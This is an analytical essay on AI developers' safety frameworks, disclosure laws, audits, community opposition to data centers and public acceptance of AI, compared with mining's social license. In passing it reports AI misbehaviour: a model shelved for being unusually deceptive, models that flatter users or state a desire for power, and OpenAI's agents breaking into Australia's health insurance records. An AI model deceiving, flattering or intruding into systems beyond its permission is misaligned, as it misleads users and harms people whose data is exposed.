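In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it removed this commitment, which had applied regardless of what other companies did. Unlike xAI, it explained the change at length. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

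The case for this change is that if one careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the most capable models may come from less careful companies. The earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another company released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act.

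This reasoning can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster if no similar model is available, but only 0.1 points if a rival already sells one, because most criminals would have used the rival's. If ten companies release such models one after another, they add 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 points in total. Each of the last nine can truthfully say that it added very little, but together they nearly doubled the risk added by the first. Each company is tempted to free ride, like the chemical companies that left accident prevention to others.

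OpenAI gave up a release even though no published rule is known to have required it to, while Anthropic dropped a published rule that might have required it to stop. The two decisions suggest that a safety framework is a poor guide to when a developer will stop, and that developers are most likely to change their promises when keeping them is about to require a large sacrifice. The second point is tentative because Anthropic never had to choose between breaking its old promise and pausing.

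xAI provides a simpler example. It had promised to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a system card. The missing document did not delay the model.

### Could a reader tell that a promise was broken?

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion a company could get 0% for not mentioning the subject, 100% for meeting the highest standard, or one of five scores in between. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

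The researchers grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, and its average of about 34% was the highest overall score. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

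The researchers scored companies against a standard that they did not expect a young industry to meet. They gave credit for what a company promised to do, regardless of whether it would do it well or at all. They scored the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which included a commitment to pause that Anthropic later dropped. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

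Changes in wording are more revealing than the totals. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, on AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, on safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
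| xAI, on telling law enforcement about a threat | "immediately" | "we may notify" |

An outsider with the right data could check whether AI research had become twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but nobody could show that Google DeepMind was wrong about "historical rates". Similarly, if xAI says only that it may notify the police, it keeps its promise whether or not it calls them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

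Some promises are specific enough that a company can clearly break them. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking its promise over Grok 4 because the company had plainly said it would share its results.

Developers can reply that nobody knows yet which safeguards will work, so a precise promise may commit them to the wrong ones. This is a good reply for risk analysis, where even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 28%. It is much weaker for governance, where such a company would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could appoint them without a research breakthrough.

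### When the law requires the document

If a law requires a company to publish a framework, publishing it is part of the company's regulatory license and is little evidence of whether the company wants public acceptance. The table shows the main requirements as of December 2026.

| Law | When it applies | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must manage serious risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give a framework to the EU's AI Office |
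| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California, plus independent audits of compliance |

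New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, some duties, including the framework requirement, apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, decide on releases and use outside evaluators. They have been able to register on a state portal since 10 November. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

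Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers must also send New York a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public may not see everything the state receives. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If so, New Yorkers will be in much the same position as the neighbors of an American reactor, who can't see INPO's grades. The European code has a similar limit, because its intended reader is a government office.

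California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine makes a published promise more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". A law that punishes broken promises could therefore lead to vaguer ones unless it also specifies what a framework must contain.

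The question of motive remains despite the laws. Companies published most of the twelve frameworks before California's law took effect, though perhaps partly to head off or influence regulation. From now on, the best evidence of motive will be what developers publish beyond the legal minimum. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to judge it would add test results they could check, including bad ones, whereas one that mainly wanted to look good would add reassuring material.

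### What outsiders gain from the documents

Developers already publish some unfavorable results. Anthropic has written about models that flatter users and state a desire for power. OpenAI wrote in a report on its models' misbehavior that the industry had not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. A company could publish such admissions to seem honest, but critics can also quote them and regulators can use them as grounds to act.

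Frontier AI developers are more open with their safety documents than INPO or the operators of British oil platforms. Stelling and colleagues could compare old and new versions of AI frameworks line by line because the companies had put them online. Their comparison is the harshest criticism of the frameworks, and it is also some of the best evidence that publishing them is useful.

There is some evidence that outside scrutiny changes what developers do. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. But the testers found these problems by examining the models, and might have found them without a published system card. Stronger evidence would be a developer changing a model because someone had criticized its published framework or system card.

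Evidence that the documents affect public opinion is much harder to find. De and colleagues did not survey readers, but they suggest surveys and experiments on how people respond to this kind of writing. The experiment that used letters from an imaginary mining company would be easy to adapt to system cards. Until someone does that, opinion polls can show whether people accept AI developers, but not whether the documents made any difference.

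### Letting auditors see what the public can't

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more will not be enough, because some details should stay secret, most readers couldn't interpret them anyway, and companies have an interest in softening bad findings. The researchers propose that independent auditors interview staff and get secure access to confidential information, including training processes and internal records. The auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

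The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular AI system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

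An audit would also expire if the company changed its model or safeguards in a way that undermined the auditors' conclusions. This would address a problem with system cards, since a developer can alter a model many times after publishing its card.

Responsible Care is a reason for caution, because its outside auditors seem to have checked companies' systems and not their results. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic similarly promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under the new proposal, auditors would also look at substance, but they need standards to judge it by, and many of those don't exist yet for frontier AI.

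An auditor who depends on a developer's fees also has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a public-interest body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. Some of these researchers work for organizations that test AI systems and might benefit if audits became standard, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

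Developers would also have to let auditors report bad news. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, every company scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to admit outside evaluators, who will be much more useful to the public if they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

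## Can the public withdraw its acceptance from AI developers?

Outside evaluators can tell people what a developer is doing, but they can't stop it. People who live near data centers, the warehouses of computers that developers use to train and run their models, have come closest to doing so. Like a mine, a data center needs its host community's land, water and power lines, and in 2026 many communities refused to host one. The models themselves are much harder to refuse, and people have used AI more and more even as they have become warier of it.

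### What the neighbors object to

Opponents of data centers mostly object for local reasons, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. They worry about utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. They also doubt the economic benefits, since a data center needs few permanent staff once it is built.

The complaint about bills is fair unless the utility charges the data center for the lines it needs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and a substation for a new data center and recovers the money over 20 years, at $50 million a year before interest. If it divides the cost among its customers by how much power they use, and the data center uses 30% of the power, the other customers pay $35 million a year. If the data center closes after five years, they have to cover all of the remaining $750 million.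 Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that the cost of such improvements "doesn't go to the developer".

Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) attributes a 76% rise in residents' bills in Virginia to one data center, which seems like a large increase for a single site to cause. The same article describes a project that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months, or about 64,000 gallons a day, before low water pressure alerted the neighbors. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, have since required a public vote to approve developments that would use more than 500,000 gallons a day. A project using 64,000 gallons a day would fall far below that limit, so people may have objected more to the secrecy than to the amount of water used.

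Secrecy was also a concern in Maine, where Joe Oliva, a spokesperson for two groups that supported a pause, said that communities wanted to be "in early and often on the conversation", according to AP's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026). Such involvement is close to what Moffat and Zhang called procedural fairness, which predicted trust in mining companies.

Supporters of data centers point to construction jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Some also dismiss the opposition. A policy analyst in Maine called many of the concerns "luddite in nature", and President Trump said that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". In the mining conflicts that Franks and colleagues studied, dismissing people's fears made conflict more likely.

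### How communities refuse

Local voters can often change the zoning rules that a data center depends on. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

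This result probably overstates how widespread the opposition is, because people are most likely to force a vote where a project has already angered them. Nine of the 40 votes were also non-binding. But the opposition extends beyond those towns. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71% of people in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

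Local governments have limited power to stop data center construction. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed pause after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to impose one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Elsewhere, St. Charles, Missouri, banned data center construction for a year in August 2025, and several Indiana counties have also adopted pauses.

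Governors and legislatures can pause construction across a whole state. According to S&P Global, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered bills for such a pause by July 2026. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed one. The table describes five states as of early December.

| State | What happened in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislature voted to pause data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 | No statewide pause, because the governor vetoed the bill |
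| New York | Governor paused new hyperscale (very large) data centers for up to a year in July | Pause in force, with a stricter bill on its way to the governor |
| Texas | Governor paused grid connections in August and environmental permits in September | Permit reviews have resumed, but the governor-elect wants a new pause |
| New Mexico | Governor-elect promised to pause new large projects on her first day | Lawmakers drafting a pause that may last 18 months |
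| Washington | Governor backed tighter regulation | Environmental justice advocates still want a pause |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one small town's project, so her veto is weak evidence that she opposed a pause. In New York, some lawmakers and upstate residents think the governor's order is too weak (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson and his critics similarly disagree about whether new rules are enough without a halt (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

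States can also stop offering tax breaks. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 98 of the 308 data center bills it reviewed from 2025 would have introduced or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of 473 a year later. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group, and most bills never become law, but the change is large. Voters in Perry, Ohio, took a middle course by requiring hyperscale data center developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees.

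### The pause in Texas

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had welcomed AI companies to the state, but in June 2026 he ordered a review of how data centers affected the grid and household bills. On 3 August he paused new grid connections for data centers while officials carried out an audit. The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). For comparison, developers in North America's main data center markets had about 7.5 gigawatts under construction in the first half of the year. Most of the projects behind the Texas requests will presumably never be built, and an audit could help officials identify the serious ones.

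On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers as well. According to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026), he also told utility regulators to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite the halt. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

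Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had attacked him over data centers. Later that month the agency resumed reviewing permits, before ERCOT had published its findings, which were due on 10 December (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). It has since issued at least one permit, for air pollution from a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans at its Starbase site (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Hinojosa takes office in January and wants approvals to stay paused until the legislature passes new protections (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026).

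Data centers alone don't explain Abbott's defeat. Hinojosa also campaigned on corruption and the cost of living, and AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa elected Texas' first Latina governor* attributes much of her victory to a bad national mood for Republicans. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats across the country that week. Abbott had courted the industry but stopped its permits six weeks before the election, which is better evidence of the issue's importance.

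### How many projects has opposition stopped?

The most widely cited counts, which look alarming for the industry, come from the research firm Data Center Watch. They combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the first report | Not given in the summary | $64 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
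| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's first report listed blocked and delayed projects separately. Opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion worth, so delays made up almost three-quarters of the total. The public summary of *Q1 2026* gives only a combined figure and doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed", and the firm sells the project-level data. A $2 billion project that starts three months late adds as much to the combined figure as a $2 billion project that the developer abandons. A project delayed from March to May might also appear in both quarters, so adding the quarterly figures together could count it twice.

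Other researchers have counted fewer cancellations. The energy research firm Sightline Climate was tracking nine in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had run late. Sightline expected 30–50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 to run late or never open. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes, along with opposition. Measuring the effect of opposition would require comparing contested projects with similar uncontested ones, since shortages could delay both.

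Opposition has not stopped the industry from growing. Data center construction in North America's main markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, up 25% from a year earlier, according to figures from the property company CBRE summarized in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Only 1.4% of existing capacity was vacant, and customers had already leased 80% of what was under construction. These figures also suggest that losing a site can hurt a developer, because it can't easily rent the same capacity elsewhere.

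A company refused by one town can still build elsewhere, and a less organized town may get the data center and its noise. Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes Tracey Hyatt Bosman, a consultant who helps companies choose sites. She called proposed local restrictions "a red flag" and said they limit where her firm looks. Statewide pauses worry the industry more. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that after New York's order, supporters of AI feared Democrats in other states would follow.

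### A site that opponents stopped, and one they haven't

The data center company Quality Technology Services spent years on a plan to build on 2,100 acres near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. The battlefield gave opponents a reason to object besides power and water use. In early July 2026, after local protests and legal challenges, the company abandoned the plan, according to S&P Global. Like the Esquel gold mine, the project was stopped before it began operating.

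In 2025 Nathan Small, a New Mexico state representative, helped negotiate a provision that cleared the way for Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in Santa Teresa, in the south of the state, that will supply computing for Oracle and OpenAI. When four lawmakers proposed a statewide pause on large data centers in July 2026, colleagues told them the idea was "dead on arrival". But data centers became a major election issue, and in September Deb Haaland, who has since won the governorship, made a pause part of her platform. Small now supports a pause too, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

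Haaland has promised to pause new projects, but that may not help the people who live beside Project Jupiter. Some lawmakers want rules on power and water that would also bind existing data centers, and one said he would accept them even if they killed the project. Micaela Lara Cadena, who helped propose the pause, suspects that the project's early backers have joined the cause to weaken it. She also rejects new rules as a compromise, saying that voters "don't want data centers". Critics of the social license in mining make much the same objection.

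### What companies offer

Developers and their partners have begun to pay, or at least promised to pay, for more of the damage. Meta has agreed to buy 7 gigawatts of power from Entergy Louisiana for its Hyperion data center. Entergy says Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years, but that estimate comes from the company selling the power, and it is too early to know whether it is right.

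A commitment to pay for new lines protects households only if it lasts as long as the debt. In the example above, a data center that paid its share but closed after five years would still leave others with $750 million to cover. This is why the Texas rules may require upfront payments, financial security and long contracts with minimum bills. Virginia has also made the largest data center companies pay for transmission lines that only they need, but payments required by law are not evidence of good will.

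Companies have mostly responded to concerns about water use with reassurance. Microsoft says its new data center design uses as little water as a restaurant, which would be a real improvement if outsiders could confirm it at each site. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Even if that is true, a town in a drought can't use an average to work out how much water the data center next door will take.

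Some companies reduce the strain on the grid by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. This may keep bills down but worsen the air, and people living nearby may prefer higher bills to the pollution. Tom's Hardware reports that Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center ran on 59 unpermitted turbines, which released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi. Amazon has permission for a gas plant that could emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

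Lawmakers in New Mexico want data centers to provide "enforceable community benefits". Enforceability matters most, as it did in the Montana ranchers' agreement, because without it, residents can do nothing if the local jobs a company promised don't appear.

### What people think of AI

Someone who blocks a data center may not object to chatbots, and data centers also run other services, such as Visa's payments. Asking people about AI is therefore a better way to find out whether they accept AI developers than looking at opposition to data centers.

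Americans have become more worried about AI. According to IPS Journal, the Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about it in 2021, and 52% in 2023. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in an earlier poll. A *Wall Street Journal* article on these polls, carried by Mint, also cites an NBC News poll in which AI's net favorability (the share of favorable views minus the share of unfavorable ones) was lower than that of the immigration agency ICE.

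Britons take a milder view of AI companies, at least relative to other industries. Most have a negative opinion of them but think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. Being less disliked than those companies is limited comfort to an AI developer, but they show that a legal business can survive for decades with a terrible reputation.

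These polls measure different things. Pew asked people to weigh their excitement about AI against their concern, so someone who is more concerned could still be very excited. Quinnipiac asked about AI's expected effects, and YouGov asked about companies. YouGov's question comes closest to asking about a social license, but a negative opinion of a company doesn't show that someone wants it to stop. A person who tolerates OpenAI and a person who rejects it might both give YouGov a negative opinion. A question like GISERA's about gas in Queensland would be more useful because it would distinguish between the two.

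IPS Journal argues that trust in government partly explains why people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are more excited about AI than Americans are. At least half of the people surveyed in each of these countries trust their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. This explanation is plausible because most people can't check a safety claim about a model and have to rely on someone else to do it. But these countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that a more trusted government would make Americans more excited about AI.

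Reassurance from experts may not be enough to convince the public, as happened with genetically modified food. About 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe, but the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. Even so, American farmers kept growing modified crops and shoppers kept eating them.

### Why people use what they distrust

People seem to be using AI more even as its reputation falls, whereas an oil company in that position might expect to lose customers. Quinnipiac found that Americans were using AI more while expecting more harm from it. ChatGPT's weekly users and the leading developers' revenue also grew.

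Part of the explanation may be that the people who use AI are not the same people who worry about it. If 55% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, well over a hundred million don't, and they could account for much of the growth in use. A poll that reported use and distrust for the same people would show how much the groups overlap.

Someone can also find AI useful and still think it bad for society. Suppose 100 million people each get $10 a month more out of a chatbot than they pay for it, while each person's use does $15 of harm a month, spread evenly over all of them. Anyone who quits loses $10 and avoids almost none of the harm, because the others carry on. So they all keep using it, though each would be $5 a month better off if everyone stopped. Someone who sees ChatGPT this way might sensibly subscribe to it and still vote for restrictions, because those would bind the other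 users too.

Many people who use AI didn't choose it themselves. An accountant may use Claude because her employer bought it and refusing would put her job at risk. Developers have worked hard to sell to employers. Anthropic and OpenAI have made deals with consulting firms that promote their models to clients, and Anthropic sends engineers to work at its customers' companies. An employer may buy a tool because it expects to save on wages, which is the effect its staff worry about.

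Consumers also have limited alternatives. Someone who objects to OpenAI in particular can switch to a rival's chatbot, much as German drivers angry about the Brent Spar could buy petrol from Shell's competitors. But someone who objects to AI in general would have to stop using it, which is more like giving up driving.

### Other ways to put pressure on a developer

Customers have done little to punish AI developers so far, and no boycott seems to have hurt one as badly as the German boycott hurt Shell. But developers depend on public opinion in other ways. According to IPS Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in, and they need new users, government contracts and data center permits to justify valuations close to $1 trillion.

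This gives investors a good deal of power over AI developers, since a company that loses money needs them to keep funding it. But investors have mostly used their power against companies that AI might replace. Earlier in 2026, investors worried about competition from AI wiped $1.6 trillion off the value of software companies, according to Mint. AI investors might still turn against executives after a disaster, as Rio Tinto's did after Juukan Gorge.

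Employees may have more influence than customers because their skills are scarce. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which may have made it easier for the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to call for slower development in September. But the break-in at Hugging Face would have put pressure on them even without the letter. If a company changed a specific decision after its staff threatened to leave, that would be a clearer sign of influence.

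Regulators have slowly started to act. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation can force a company to hand over documents and can lead to a lawsuit, but it isn't itself a penalty and can end without public action.

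The companies have meanwhile tried to reassure people. In April 2026 OpenAI published policy proposals that included a four-day workweek and a public fund that would invest in AI and share the returns with citizens. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said "we do feel an urgency to this conversation". The company also bought TBPN, a podcast friendly to the technology industry. Publishing the proposals cost OpenAI very little, and they would cost it more only if governments adopted them, so for now they are closer to legitimation than to a concession. Amba Kak, a former Federal Trade Commission adviser who now campaigns for AI regulation, thinks that companies can no longer oppose every rule and have decided to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

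That may also explain the accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the public has fewer rights against the companies than the ranchers in Montana have against a mine.

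## Where does the comparison between mines and AI models fail?

The ranchers in Montana won rights against a mining company partly because they lived beside its mines, could sue over its permits, and knew it couldn't move the ore. People who want similar influence over an AI model have few of these advantages, and how few depends on how the developer releases it. The developer of a hosted model runs it on computers the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

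The table compares both kinds of model with a mine on six conditions that help people refuse a social license and make the refusal effective.

| Condition | Mine | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on an identifiable group | Usually | For some harms, such as lost jobs | For some harms |
| The group can observe the harm | Dust, yes; a weak dam, no | Bad answers, yes; rare misuse, mostly no | The same, though outsiders can test the model freely |
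| People can block a physical point | Roads and power lines | Data centers, but the model can run elsewhere | Hardly, once people have copies |
| The capital cannot move | The ore can't | The buildings can't, but the model can | The model is already everywhere |
| People have time to object first | Often years | Rarely, for a particular release | Rarely, and the release is final |
| People can stop it afterwards | Yes, though damage may remain | Yes, through the developer or a government | Practically no |

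### Who is harmed, and can they tell?

Some harms from AI do fall on people who can organize. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, and their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The writers could identify one another and withhold their scripts. But the contract does not bind the companies that train the models.

If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere, and nobody could list them in advance. Each of the billions of people who share that risk bears only a small part of it, and so has much less reason to spend evenings at meetings about AI than a family beside a haul road has to attend meetings about the mine.

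People also need to notice a harm before they can object to it. The pulp mill in British Columbia paid for odor control after its neighbors complained hundreds of times a year. Similarly, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, users complained that it now flattered them absurdly, and the company withdrew the update within days.

People get no such warning of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, which no town would tolerate from a mine. But the chance of getting through five years without the model causing the disaster is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. People would see almost the same record from a harmless model, so they can learn almost nothing about the risk from those five years.

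Mines can also pose hidden dangers. The people living below the Samarco dam in Brazil didn't know how dangerous it was until it collapsed. A social license works badly for any danger that people can't see. It works better for mining mainly because so much of a mine's harm is dust, noise and dirty water, which people notice.

Outsiders can test open-weight models more easily because they don't need the developer's permission. But a developer can look for misuse of its hosted model and close the accounts involved, while nobody can monitor private copies of an open-weight model.

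### What can people block?

Protesters stopped the Las Bambas mine by blocking a road. The closest AI equivalent to a mine is a data center. In 2026 Seattle's city council voted 9–0 for a pause on large new data centers, and Common Dreams' *'We're Not a Company Town'* reports that two of the four companies with proposals had already dropped theirs. But people in Seattle can still use, and be harmed by, models that run elsewhere.

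A copper deposit can't be moved, so a village that keeps a mine out protects its own river. An AI developer that loses a site has less computing to sell, but it can copy its model to another data center, and losing the site doesn't make the model safer.

### Before a release and after it

Because a mine takes years to plan, the residents of Esquel could vote on one while the company was still completing its permits. People rarely get such a chance with an AI model. The public learned that GPT-6.1 Astra was unusually deceptive only after OpenAI had decided to shelve it. In Britain, a parliamentary committee found in September 2026 that even regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

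AI developers release new models every few months, so people who dislike one can press for conditions on the next. This is closer to the continuing relationship that Vanclay describes than to a vote on a single project. Such pressure works for problems like flattery or bad medical advice, but if a model caused a catastrophe, conditions on the next release would come too late.

Once an AI model is out, a regulator's ability to stop its use depends partly on how it was released, as two cases in Italy show. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. In January 2025, the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek's app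 disappeared from Italian app stores that week, but its main models were open-weight, so Italians could still download and run them.

Closing a mine stops the blasting, but people who have copies of an open-weight model can keep using them after its developer shuts down. Neither shutdown undoes earlier damage, and nobody can rebuild the rock shelters destroyed at Juukan Gorge.

### Users, warnings and rivals

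People who sign up for ChatGPT accept OpenAI's terms. The patients whose records are in Australia's public health insurance system had accepted no such terms when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Villagers beside a mine similarly bear its pollution whether or not they buy copper, but they know which mine is responsible. The British committee noted that people are often unaware that an AI system is affecting them. A developer's hundreds of millions of users are therefore good evidence that people find its product useful, but much weaker evidence that everyone at risk accepts it.

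AI developers also warn the public about their own products in a way that mining companies don't. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Officials would probably order a mining company to drain a dam if the company announced that the dam might kill everyone downstream.

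AI companies' warnings about their technology may be sincere. They may also make the companies look responsible, or suggest that only the people who built the technology can control it. A company can have all of these motives at once, so they are hard to tell apart. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent, a warning helps inform people but does not give them a chance to refuse.

AI developers often argue that stopping would be pointless because a less careful company or another country would carry on. If ten similar developers each cause a tenth of the total risk, a country that closes one of them reduces the risk to its own people by at most 10%, and by less if the other nine take over its customers. By contrast, a village that refuses a mine avoids all of that mine's dust, even if another mine opens in the next province.

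This is probably the most serious difference, because it weakens people's reason to refuse as well as their ability to. It is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to continue. But it supports a joint limit at least as well as it supports continuing, since the whole risk would disappear if all ten developers stopped together.

### Restraining an industry without a host community

The public has restrained other industries whose harm spreads far beyond any one neighborhood, so the lack of a host community doesn't by itself prevent the public from restraining AI developers.

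European shoppers rejected genetically modified food even though they couldn't see any harm from it and most scientists thought there was none. British supermarkets took modified ingredients out of their own-brand products in 1999, and European Union countries blocked approvals of new modified crops from the late 1990s until 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delays had broken trade rules, yet European farmers still grow very little of these crops. Europeans didn't think their refusal was futile, even though competing American farmers had kept planting the crops.

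This worked because a company needed official approval before it could sell a modified crop, and because European law required labels, which let shoppers choose another brand without understanding genetics. Campaigners could also target a few large supermarkets that cared about their reputations.

Governments could measure the cause of climate change even though the harm was global. Since 2005, European power plants and factories have had to hand over an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Officials can check these emissions largely from the fuel burned. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut emissions faster, which a campaign group and almost 900 citizens had won. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. But global emissions are far higher than when governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, so the restraint has been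 slow and partial.

Nuclear operators need a license before they start a reactor, and a government can order them to shut it down, as Germany's did after an accident in Japan.

In all of these cases people acted mostly through a state that could approve a product in advance, measure what a company did, or close the company down. A state could do much of this for hosted models. Italy has already blocked one, and a government could require labels on products that use AI or a license for very large training runs, which need data centers too big to hide easily. A state would have much more trouble controlling a model that people had already downloaded or that a hostile country had trained.

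The examples are good evidence that the public can refuse an industry even when its harm is diffuse. But they don't show that a social license would be enough for AI, because these industries were restrained mainly by their regulatory license.

### A health-data program that lost its social license

England's care.data program is a closer precedent, because it dealt in information and had no host community. Under a law passed in 2012, family doctors had to send patients' records to a national center every month unless a patient opted out. The National Health Service (NHS) wanted the data for purposes including planning and research. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, the NHS sent 26.5 million households leaflets that didn't mention care.data directly.

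Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, point out that the leaflet explained the benefits but not the risks, and did not include an opt-out form. Within weeks, patients and doctors objected so strongly that the NHS suspended the program in February 2014. The NHS closed it in 2016.

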